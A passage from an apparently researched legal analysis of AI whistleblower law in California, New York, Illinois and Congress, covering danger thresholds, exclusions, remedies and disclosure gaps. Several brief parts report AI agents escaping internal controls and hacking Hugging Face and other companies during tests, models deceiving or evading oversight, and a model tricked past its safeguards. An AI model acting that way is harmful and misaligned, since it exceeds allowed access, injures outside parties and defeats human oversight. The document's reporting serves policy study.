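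Expected deaths are not the legal test, so uncertainty can help an employee. If the toll at the plant could be anywhere between 10 and 90, there is a real chance that it would exceed 50, even if the average forecast is 49. Few forecasts about AI are precise enough to rule out a 51st victim. The threshold will more often cause trouble when the harm is spread over several incidents or happens in a way the Act doesn't list:

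| What the employee expects | Catastrophic risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A runaway model kills 49 people in one accident | No | The toll must be above 50 |
| The same accident also seriously injures two others | Yes | Deaths and serious injuries count together |
| A model gives expert help with a weapon, with a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths | Probably | A court must consider the risk material |
| Ten separate accidents kill 20 people each | No | No single incident passes 50 |
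| A person directs a model's cyberattack on hospitals, killing 200 | Probably not | The attack has human oversight |
| A model steals $2 billion with nobody supervising it | Yes | The loss is above $1 billion |
| A scandal takes $2 billion off the developer's market value | No | Loss of equity value does not count |

The rule about equity concerns what counts as damage to property, so a fall in a company's share price can't make a smaller harm count as a catastrophe. San Francisco Public Press misread the rule to mean that a whistleblower could not sue to recover such a loss.

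The single-incident rule could exclude some very deadly products. At the September hearing, Wiener mentioned models that had tried to get children to kill themselves, and said such cases "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill". They almost certainly don't, because each death would be a separate incident and the model's conduct is hard to fit into any of the three categories.

The requirement that a model act without meaningful human oversight also limits what the Act covers. LawAI concludes that the Act does not cover a cyberattack, murder or theft that a person directs a model to commit, no matter how many people it hurts. The model Bullock and Arnold imagined is a borderline case. It could plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks once somebody had tricked it into ignoring its safeguards, so a person would start the attack but the model might do everything else. The clause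 on weapons avoids this difficulty because it covers help that a model gives to a person.

The Act also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The engineer's company could therefore argue, as it could have under SB 1047, that its model only repeats information from published papers.

Another exclusion covers "lawful activity of the federal government". Luskin objects that lawful government activity can be very dangerous, citing the atomic bomb tests in Nevada. An employee worried about a military use of a model might have no protection under the danger clause, even if many lives were at risk.

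### How the bill changed

The March 27, 2025 version of the bill protected reports of "critical risks", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025). By July, the bill referred to catastrophic risks and set the threshold at more than 100 people. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, contains amendments that Wiener had agreed to make. They lowered the threshold to 50 and added a fifth type of critical safety incident, in which a model first crosses a danger threshold in its developer's safety plan.

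That addition would have suited the engineer well. If the pathogen results had put the model over such a threshold, the company would have had to tell the attorney general within 15 days, and an employee could have reported its failure to do so. The fifth type is not in the final law. Many other terms also changed between July and September:

| Subject | After the July amendments | Final law |
|---|---|---|
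| Who can report a danger | Employees and corporate officers, plus contractors, advisers and board members who work on catastrophic risk | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Outside evaluators | Developers could not use contracts to stop them from reporting | No protection |
| What they can report | Activities that pose a catastrophic risk | Activities that pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk |
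| How the harm occurs | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in one | The model conducts one with no meaningful human oversight |
| Stolen weights | An incident even if nobody is harmed | An incident only if harm results |
| Deception by a model | An incident whenever it happens outside a test | An incident only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
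| Highest civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

According to San Francisco Public Press, the whistleblower terms were rewritten between September 2 and 5. In its second *SB 53* (2025) analysis, for the September 11 hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill had been narrowed to address opponents' concerns. One listed change limited some types of critical safety incident to those that result in harm.

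The danger clause never required harm. The harm-first reading probably arose because the list of incidents began to require harm at about the same time as employees outside safety roles lost the right to report a danger. Anyone comparing the July and September texts would see more mentions of harm and less protection, and could easily assume that one explained the other.

Even people following the bill closely could miss what had changed. The committee's list mentions that contractors had lost protection but omits that most ordinary employees were no longer protected when reporting a danger. The analysis also warns that supporters and opponents might not have had time to update their positions. On September 13, Bloomberg Government's *AI Safety Disclosure Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2025) still reported that the bill protected contractors.

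The bill passed easily. The committee approved it 12–1 and the Assembly passed it 45–7 the next day, according to a Senate floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). The Senate agreed to the changes 29–8 on September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

It is less clear who wanted each change. Adam Billen of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, told the committee that the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties. When the newspaper asked Wiener about them, he said he could not recall the details, and his office would not name the people involved.

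In a July letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and allied trade groups objected to calling contractors "employees" because this could cause legal confusion about their status. They suggested the term "covered person", which would have included both employees and contractors. The final law went further than the groups had proposed and dropped contractors altogether.

### Trade secrets and unfair use

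According to the same letter, the whistleblower section needed more safeguards against abuse, which could damage a developer's trade secrets, intellectual property and reputation. Even a rule limited to people who work on serious risks might cover everyone involved in testing a model or in its "trust and safety" work. Gandhi told the newspaper that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team on these points, and that Encode took seriously the companies' wish not to be "dragged in public or in private" by whistleblowers.

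SB 53 already addresses much of the understandable concern about secrets by protecting reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, but not to the press. Employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law, and officials must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets before passing a report on. Restricting the danger clause to safety staff adds little protection for secrets, since those employees probably know more of them than a salesperson does.

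The concern about unfair use is stronger because the Hamburg experiment gives it some support. But the danger clause, like SB 1047's, requires an employee to have reasonable cause to fear an enormous harm, and few employees could invent convincing evidence of one.

Supporters of a narrow rule can also argue that safety staff will send better reports. LawAI accepts this as an advantage, since those staff are likely to be best placed to judge the risks of serious incidents. But safety staff aren't always the ones who notice a problem. Ed Pierson, who warned Boeing about its 737 factory, was a production manager. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers and had backed an early draft, told the newspaper that the broadest definition protects both whistleblowers and the people their employers might harm.

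Business groups still wanted a stricter rule after the September changes. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wrote that California's existing law was "intentionally tied to actions that are illegal", which made clear who was protected. They argued that researchers often disagree about what is risky, so employees and companies would interpret "specific and substantial danger" differently.

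New York's Business Council had made much the same argument for the state's old rule requiring an actual violation. The argument is weaker in an industry where the law leaves companies to write most of their own safety rules. Federal agencies and courts have also worked for decades with wording nearly identical to this phrase.

The groups also wrote, incorrectly, that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act already protects reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. The Act covers fraud and breaches of securities rules. They cited a California law on unsafe working conditions too, but it would not help an engineer worried about what a model might do to the public.

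Wiener has made the opposite mistake, overstating how new the law is. He told the newspaper that SB 53 was the first law he knew of to protect reports of a safety practice that might be legal. The federal danger standard is much older, and New York has applied one to private employers since 2022. SB 53 did add a protection that California's general whistleblower law lacked.

### What happens after a report

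SB 53 gives an employee who suffers retaliation some strong rights in court. It uses the two-step test of causation that Ganz and Koch recommend. The employee can also ask a judge for a temporary order, for instance to halt a dismissal. The judge must consider how refusing the order might discourage other employees from speaking up, and an appeal does not suspend the order.

The remedies are less certain. Luskin points out that the Act does not mention back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages. LawAI thinks a successful employee would be entitled to damages, but notes that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million.

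Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. They must give the employee monthly updates and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use this channel, but needs reasonable cause for that belief to sue for retaliation. An employee who reports an honest but poorly supported concern could therefore use the channel properly, be identified by the company, and have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company fires them for it.

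Protecting the employee also doesn't oblige anyone to deal with the danger. According to LawAI, California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless the company has broken the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. The attorney general can pass the engineer's letter to the governor, the Legislature, the federal government or a state agency. But the company could still release the model if doing so is lawful, even if the engineer keeps the job.

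Ganz and Koch object that this leaves too much to individual employees. Developers must publish or submit assessments of catastrophic risk, but they argue that until harm has occurred, developers have no duty to report the specifics of a new danger or to act on one that is likely to cause harm. They want the state to demand more detail from companies, so that fewer employees have to risk their careers to provide it.

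They also cite a survey by Koch's organisation, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, in which every respondent from a leading AI company had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. They don't give the number of respondents, so the survey can't show how common this view is. The attorney general's office has since said it is hiring an AI expert.

Beginning on January 1, 2027, the attorney general must produce an annual report on the disclosures the office has reviewed from covered employees, which will provide the first official figures on the law's use. The report will contain only anonymous, combined information and omit anything that could compromise an employee's confidentiality or a company's trade secrets. Because there are so few frontier developers, it may not include much detail.

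The annual report need not include violations that employees outside safety roles report under section 1102.5, or concerns that employees raise only with their managers or a federal authority. A low number could mean that there was little to report, that employees were afraid, or that they didn't know whether they were covered. By the same date, California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but the Act does not require it to review the definitions of covered employee or catastrophic risk.

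## 2026: New York, Illinois and Congress choose their triggers

New York and Illinois have copied most of the rules for AI companies in California's SB 53, in laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois also copied the whistleblower clause. New York did not, so AI workers there rely on section 740, the general whistleblower statute the state rewrote in 2022. Congress has been considering a broader rule since May 2025 but has not passed it.

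### New York relies on its general law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act once had a whistleblower clause. According to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*, an early version would have barred large developers from punishing employees who told their employer or the attorney general about a "substantial risk of critical harm". Employees would have needed reasonable cause for their belief, and a company that retaliated could have had to pay up to $10,000 per employee for each violation.

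The clause was gone by the time Governor Hochul signed the Act in December 2025. None of the section headings in Public.Law's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* mentions employees. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul thought the bill imposed broad duties without enough detail, and she had agreed with the legislature on changes that brought it closer to SB 53. She signed those changes on March 27, 2026. In the version the New York State Senate published, none of the amended Act's ten section headings mentions whistleblowers.

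Dropping the clause hurt AI workers in New York less than it might seem, because section 740 already protects employees who reasonably believe there is a violation or a substantial and specific danger to the public. It covers employees of any company, not just large AI developers, and sets no minimum level of harm. Section 740 is at least as good for the engineer with the pathogen results, but the dropped clause might have been better for a researcher with a broad worry about future systems, who could describe a substantial risk but not a specific danger.

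In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices that could put New Yorkers at risk. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) reports that the request named no company or investigation and applied to anyone with relevant inside knowledge. People can report anonymously through a portal on the office's website. The office can also act on breaches of the state's data-security law and alleged violations of the federal law against computer hacking. In November, James announced a unit that will enforce AI developers' new duties from January, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026).

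The appeal's words "unsafe or illegal" fit section 740, which protects reports of both. But according to the text in Case Western Reserve University's *NY Whistleblower Law* (2025), the section protects a report to a public body only if the employee has first made a good-faith effort to notify the employer or one of the statute's exceptions applies. A worker who goes straight to the portal may therefore have no protection if the company later works out who wrote the report. Telling a supervisor first avoids this problem but gives the company a reason to suspect that worker.

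### Illinois now has two danger standards

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026, after both houses passed it nearly unanimously in May, according to CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large developers have another year before they must publish safety frameworks and hire outside auditors to check their compliance.

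Section 20 of the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315, now called the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, nearly copies California's whistleblower clause. It has the same reasonable-cause test, the same size threshold and the same three ways in which a model must cause the harm.

Two small differences make the Illinois clause narrower. In Illinois, the danger must come from a frontier model, whereas California also covers smaller models from the same developer. Illinois counts a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury, while California's Labor Code also counts theft that leads to loss of property. That weakens the argument that ordinary security staff are covered employees in Illinois.

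SB 315 also amends Illinois's general Whistleblower Act, which has protected reports of danger since January 2025. The two statutes overlap, and the older one is broader on nearly every point:

| | AI Safety Measures Act, section 20 | Whistleblower Act, section 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Staff of frontier developers who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees generally |
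| What they must believe | Reasonable cause to believe | Good-faith belief |
| Which dangers | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | A substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety, with no minimum |
| Which violations | Violations of the AI Safety Measures Act | Violations of any state or federal law, rule or regulation |
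| Who can receive the report | The state emergency management agency, the attorney general, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues | Government and law enforcement agencies, supervisors, officers and board members |

A salesperson in Chicago who saw the pathogen results could report them under Illinois's general whistleblower law, but a colleague with the same job in San Francisco could not rely on SB 53. California's danger clause filled a gap in the state's general law, which covers only violations. Illinois's general law already covered dangers. Illinois is therefore an exception, like New York, among states that mostly protect only reports of violations, though Sayidali and colleagues single out only New York.

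An employee who suffers retaliation will probably need the general law anyway. The AI Safety Measures Act forbids retaliation but, unlike SB 53, does not let employees sue the company over it. The Act's civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply to missing documents, false statements, skipped audits, unreported incidents and failures to follow a framework, but not to retaliation.

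Section 20 does add some useful protections. Companies must tell covered employees about their rights, and they may not use contracts to block reports that either statute protects. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel like California's.

The amendment to the Whistleblower Act may matter more. It protects anyone who discloses a violation of the AI Safety Measures Act in good faith, and it doesn't list who may receive the disclosure. METR suggests that it may therefore protect an employee who goes to the press or the public, which section 740 and SB 53 do not. The amendment covers only violations, so the engineer could perhaps tell a journalist that the company had lied about its tests, but not that it was lawfully about to release a dangerous model.

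The Act also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts "any covered employee report made under Section 30" from public-records requests, but employees' reports come under section 20, not section 30. Someone requesting a whistleblower's report could argue that the exemption doesn't cover it. A court might well correct the number, but an employee deciding whether to write to the state can't be certain of that.

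### The federal bill's extra condition

Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect reports of three things:

- a lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology
- a violation of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI
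- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger from AI, whether to the public's health and safety or to national security

The bill sets no minimum for casualties or for the computing power used to build a model. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. They could report to federal regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, or people inside the company with authority to act, but the list does not include the press.

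This bill's security clause lets an employee who discovers that thieves could copy a model's weights report the weakness before anyone exploits it. Even a theft that has already happened may not count as an incident the company must report under SB 53 until somebody is hurt.

The third item adds a condition to the danger standard, and that condition is the most disputed part of the bill. Federal employees need to reveal only a danger, but the bill would require an AI worker to reveal that someone had failed to respond to the danger appropriately. Gitau and colleagues, who want Congress to pass the bill, call this language unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and ask for its removal.

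Gitau and colleagues object that an employee would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. They also object that the bill does not define an appropriate response, so courts would need years to work out what one is. Finally, they argue that a company that had done almost anything could say it had responded appropriately, which would give it a "built-in defence".

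The first objection is somewhat overstated. The bill protects a report of conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" to be a violation, so the employee would not have to prove that the response was inadequate. They would still need reasonable grounds for two beliefs instead of one, and evidence that the response was inadequate may be hard to get, because an engineer who can test a model may not know what the board has decided to do about the results.

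The other two objections are stronger. Companies seldom ignore a serious warning completely. After Roger Boisjoly's 1985 memo about the space shuttle's seals, Morton Thiokol formed a team within weeks. A lawyer could have called that an appropriate response, even though the team's members soon complained that they had too little help. Boeing could likewise have pointed out that it had looked into Ed Pierson's warnings about the 737 factory and found nothing.

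Read literally, the bill might protect an employee's second warning about a danger but not the first. If an employee discovers a danger in the morning and tells a manager that afternoon, nobody has had time to respond, so the employee cannot yet report a failure to respond. The employee could argue that the company should have found the danger sooner, but "respond" suggests that somebody already knew about it. The engineer with the pathogen results avoids this problem only because the manager has already decided to release the model.

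The condition has a purpose, even if nobody intended it as more than a turn of phrase. Powerful AI may carry some danger however careful a company is, and the extra words limit protection to cases in which the company has done something wrong. They also spare a company that is already fixing a problem from having its staff report it to the government. But the bill would only forbid a company to punish the person who reported a dangerous model, not punish the company for having one, and a company that is handling the danger well can easily obey that rule.

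Even without the condition, the standard would exclude many forecasts. Bullock and Arnold expect that a report of "highly speculative future harms" would probably not qualify as a substantial and specific danger. A researcher who fears that systems a few years away will escape human control would therefore have a difficult case either way.

The bill is stronger on what happens after retaliation. An employee would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department had not decided it within 180 days. An employee who won would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. No employment contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into arbitration.

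Gitau and colleagues still found several gaps. The bill covers only violations of federal law, so someone who reported a breach of SB 53 or the RAISE Act would have to rely on state protection. Researchers at an outside organisation testing a developer's models might have no claim against that developer, because they don't work for it. Unlike section 740, the bill has no provision on employers who threaten workers over their immigration status, which matters in an industry with many staff on visas.

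### Where the proposals stand

The Senate and House versions of the bill are both still pending, according to Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation*. In mid-2025 Bullock and Arnold saw support from both parties and no substantial resistance from industry, but noted that federal legislation is hard to pass in general. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

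In June 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons tried a quicker route by introducing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. In August, Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote. The original bill already covers independent contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors. The amendment has not become law.

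The third proposal, the Great American AI Act, is a discussion draft, published for comment before its formal introduction. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes a narrower trigger. The draft would protect employees and independent contractors who lawfully report "a violation of federal AI law", and the summary mentions no protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. The remedies, including double back pay, resemble those in Grassley's bill.

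This trigger would cover more than it would have in 2024, because the draft would also create new federal duties that a company could violate. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents, and hire licensed outside organisations to judge whether the developers were reducing catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. An employee could report that a developer had broken its framework before anyone was hurt. But each developer would write its own framework, so if a lax one allowed the release, the engineer would face the same difficulty as under Anthropic's 2024 proposal.

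The draft's effect on state law may matter more than its own whistleblower clause. For three years, the draft would override state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, says the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 but preserve laws that apply generally, including workplace protections.

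Section 740 and Illinois's Whistleblower Act should survive federal preemption because they apply generally. SB 53's danger clause is at greater risk because it applies only to frontier developers, even though it is in the Labor Code. If courts decided that the federal act overrode the clause, safety staff in California would lose the right to report a danger that breaks no law, while workers in New York and Illinois would keep it. The draft would probably strengthen protection for contractors in California but could weaken it for safety staff who report dangers, although Trahan's office presents it as raising the best state whistleblower rules to a national standard.

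### A warning before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had got past its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing a model's cybersecurity abilities at the time. Other cases followed. Anthropic reported that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*

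Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who saw the danger beforehand and told the government. The answer depends on the details. Suppose an employee on OpenAI's safety staff, whose job covers the risk of losing control of a model, concludes from earlier test results that the agents could get out and break into other companies' computers. The employee tells a manager, who decides to go ahead with the test. The employee then writes to a state attorney general and a federal agency. Nobody has been harmed, and the employee knows of no law that forbids the test.

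| Law | Would it protect the employee? | Reason | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, reports of danger | Probably not | The employee's job qualifies, and the Act covers both unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade control | The employee must have grounds to fear more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| SB 53, reports of violations | Possibly | A large developer must follow its own published safety framework | The framework may not have promised the safeguard that was missing |
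| Section 740, for an employee in New York | Possibly | A reasonable belief in a specific danger is enough, and there is no minimum harm | A break-in to a company's computers may not endanger "public health or safety" |
| Present federal law | Probably not | The federal danger standard doesn't cover private employees in general | It might apply if the test was part of work under a federal contract |
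| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if Congress passes it | Probably | It covers dangers to public safety and national security, with no minimum harm | OpenAI could argue that it had responded appropriately |

Under SB 53, the feared harm is probably too small. The incident closely matches the Act's list of ways a model might cause a catastrophe, but a break-in at one start-up is unlikely to kill anyone or do $1 billion of damage. The employee could argue that an attack on Hugging Face could spread, because many companies download models and software from it. That might be true, but the employee would need evidence for this second prediction as well as for the escape.

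Section 740 has no size threshold, but the danger must still be to public health or safety. A court would probably accept evidence that the agents could reach a hospital or a power company, but it might not accept evidence that they could read a start-up's private data. Illinois's Whistleblower Act would raise the same doubt, although it requires only a good-faith belief.

The employee might do better in New York by reporting a suspected violation. Hacking is a crime, but it is unclear whether a company commits one when its software breaks in somewhere without instructions. Merken and Scarcella note that prosecutors could argue that the company recklessly or knowingly allowed the break-in. The employee's warning would strengthen that argument, because the manager could no longer say that nobody had foreseen the danger. So the employee would have a better claim to protection if they reported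 to the attorney general after the manager dismissed the warning rather than before.

The federal bill's security clause probably doesn't apply, because it concerns AI technology that a person might steal or acquire, not AI agents that leave a test and attack someone else. The employee would have to use the danger clause. The manager's decision to go ahead helps the employee's case, since it looks like a failure to respond. If the manager had instead added a weak safeguard and then run the test, OpenAI could have called that an appropriate response.

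The agents did escape, but none of these laws requires a warning to come true. A court would ask what the employee could reasonably have believed on the day of the report, so the answers in the table would be the same if the agents had not escaped. The incident does help people who give similar warnings now. Before July, an employer could have called an escape speculative, but an employee can now point to several cases, which make the harm look more likely and the belief more reasonable.

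### Companies often need not disclose a near miss

The law leaves a similar gap for companies. Merken and Scarcella found no broad US requirement for AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by a model if it has not yet caused concrete harm. Various general rules cover parts of the problem:

- A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors.
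- Every state requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data.
- The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers about the safety of its products.

A company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may fall under none of these. SB 53 does not close the gap, because three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require harm, and the fourth, deception by a model, excludes tests designed to provoke deception. Whether an escape during a cybersecurity test counts would depend on what the model did and what the test was for.

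METR notes that New York and Illinois will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline won't apply to events that fall outside the definition of such an incident, and Illinois's definition requires harm in the same three cases out of four. Illinois will also let members of the public report critical safety incidents, but under the same definition.

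The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter. According to METR, it gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights. They must report the theft even if nobody has used the stolen model to hurt anyone.

Several proposals in Congress would deal with dangerous behaviour before it causes harm. One bill would require companies to report behaviour such as a model's attempts to evade human oversight. Merken and Scarcella report that its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Senators have also considered a duty of care that would require companies to show they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm, and the Commerce Secretary could demand evidence of those steps. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment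 language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked in August for another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to include language on containing AI systems, and for a committee to take it up in September.

The Great American AI Act would require reports to a federal office by the same deadlines as California's law. If the draft also adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident, most escapes that hurt nobody would still not count as one.

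A duty to report near misses would also help employees, even if the whistleblower law covered only violations. If a company had to report every escape from a test and concealed one, an employee could report the concealment as a violation even though nobody had been hurt. The duty would not help the employee who saw the danger before the July test, because OpenAI had no escape to report until the agents got out. Only a danger standard would cover a warning that early.
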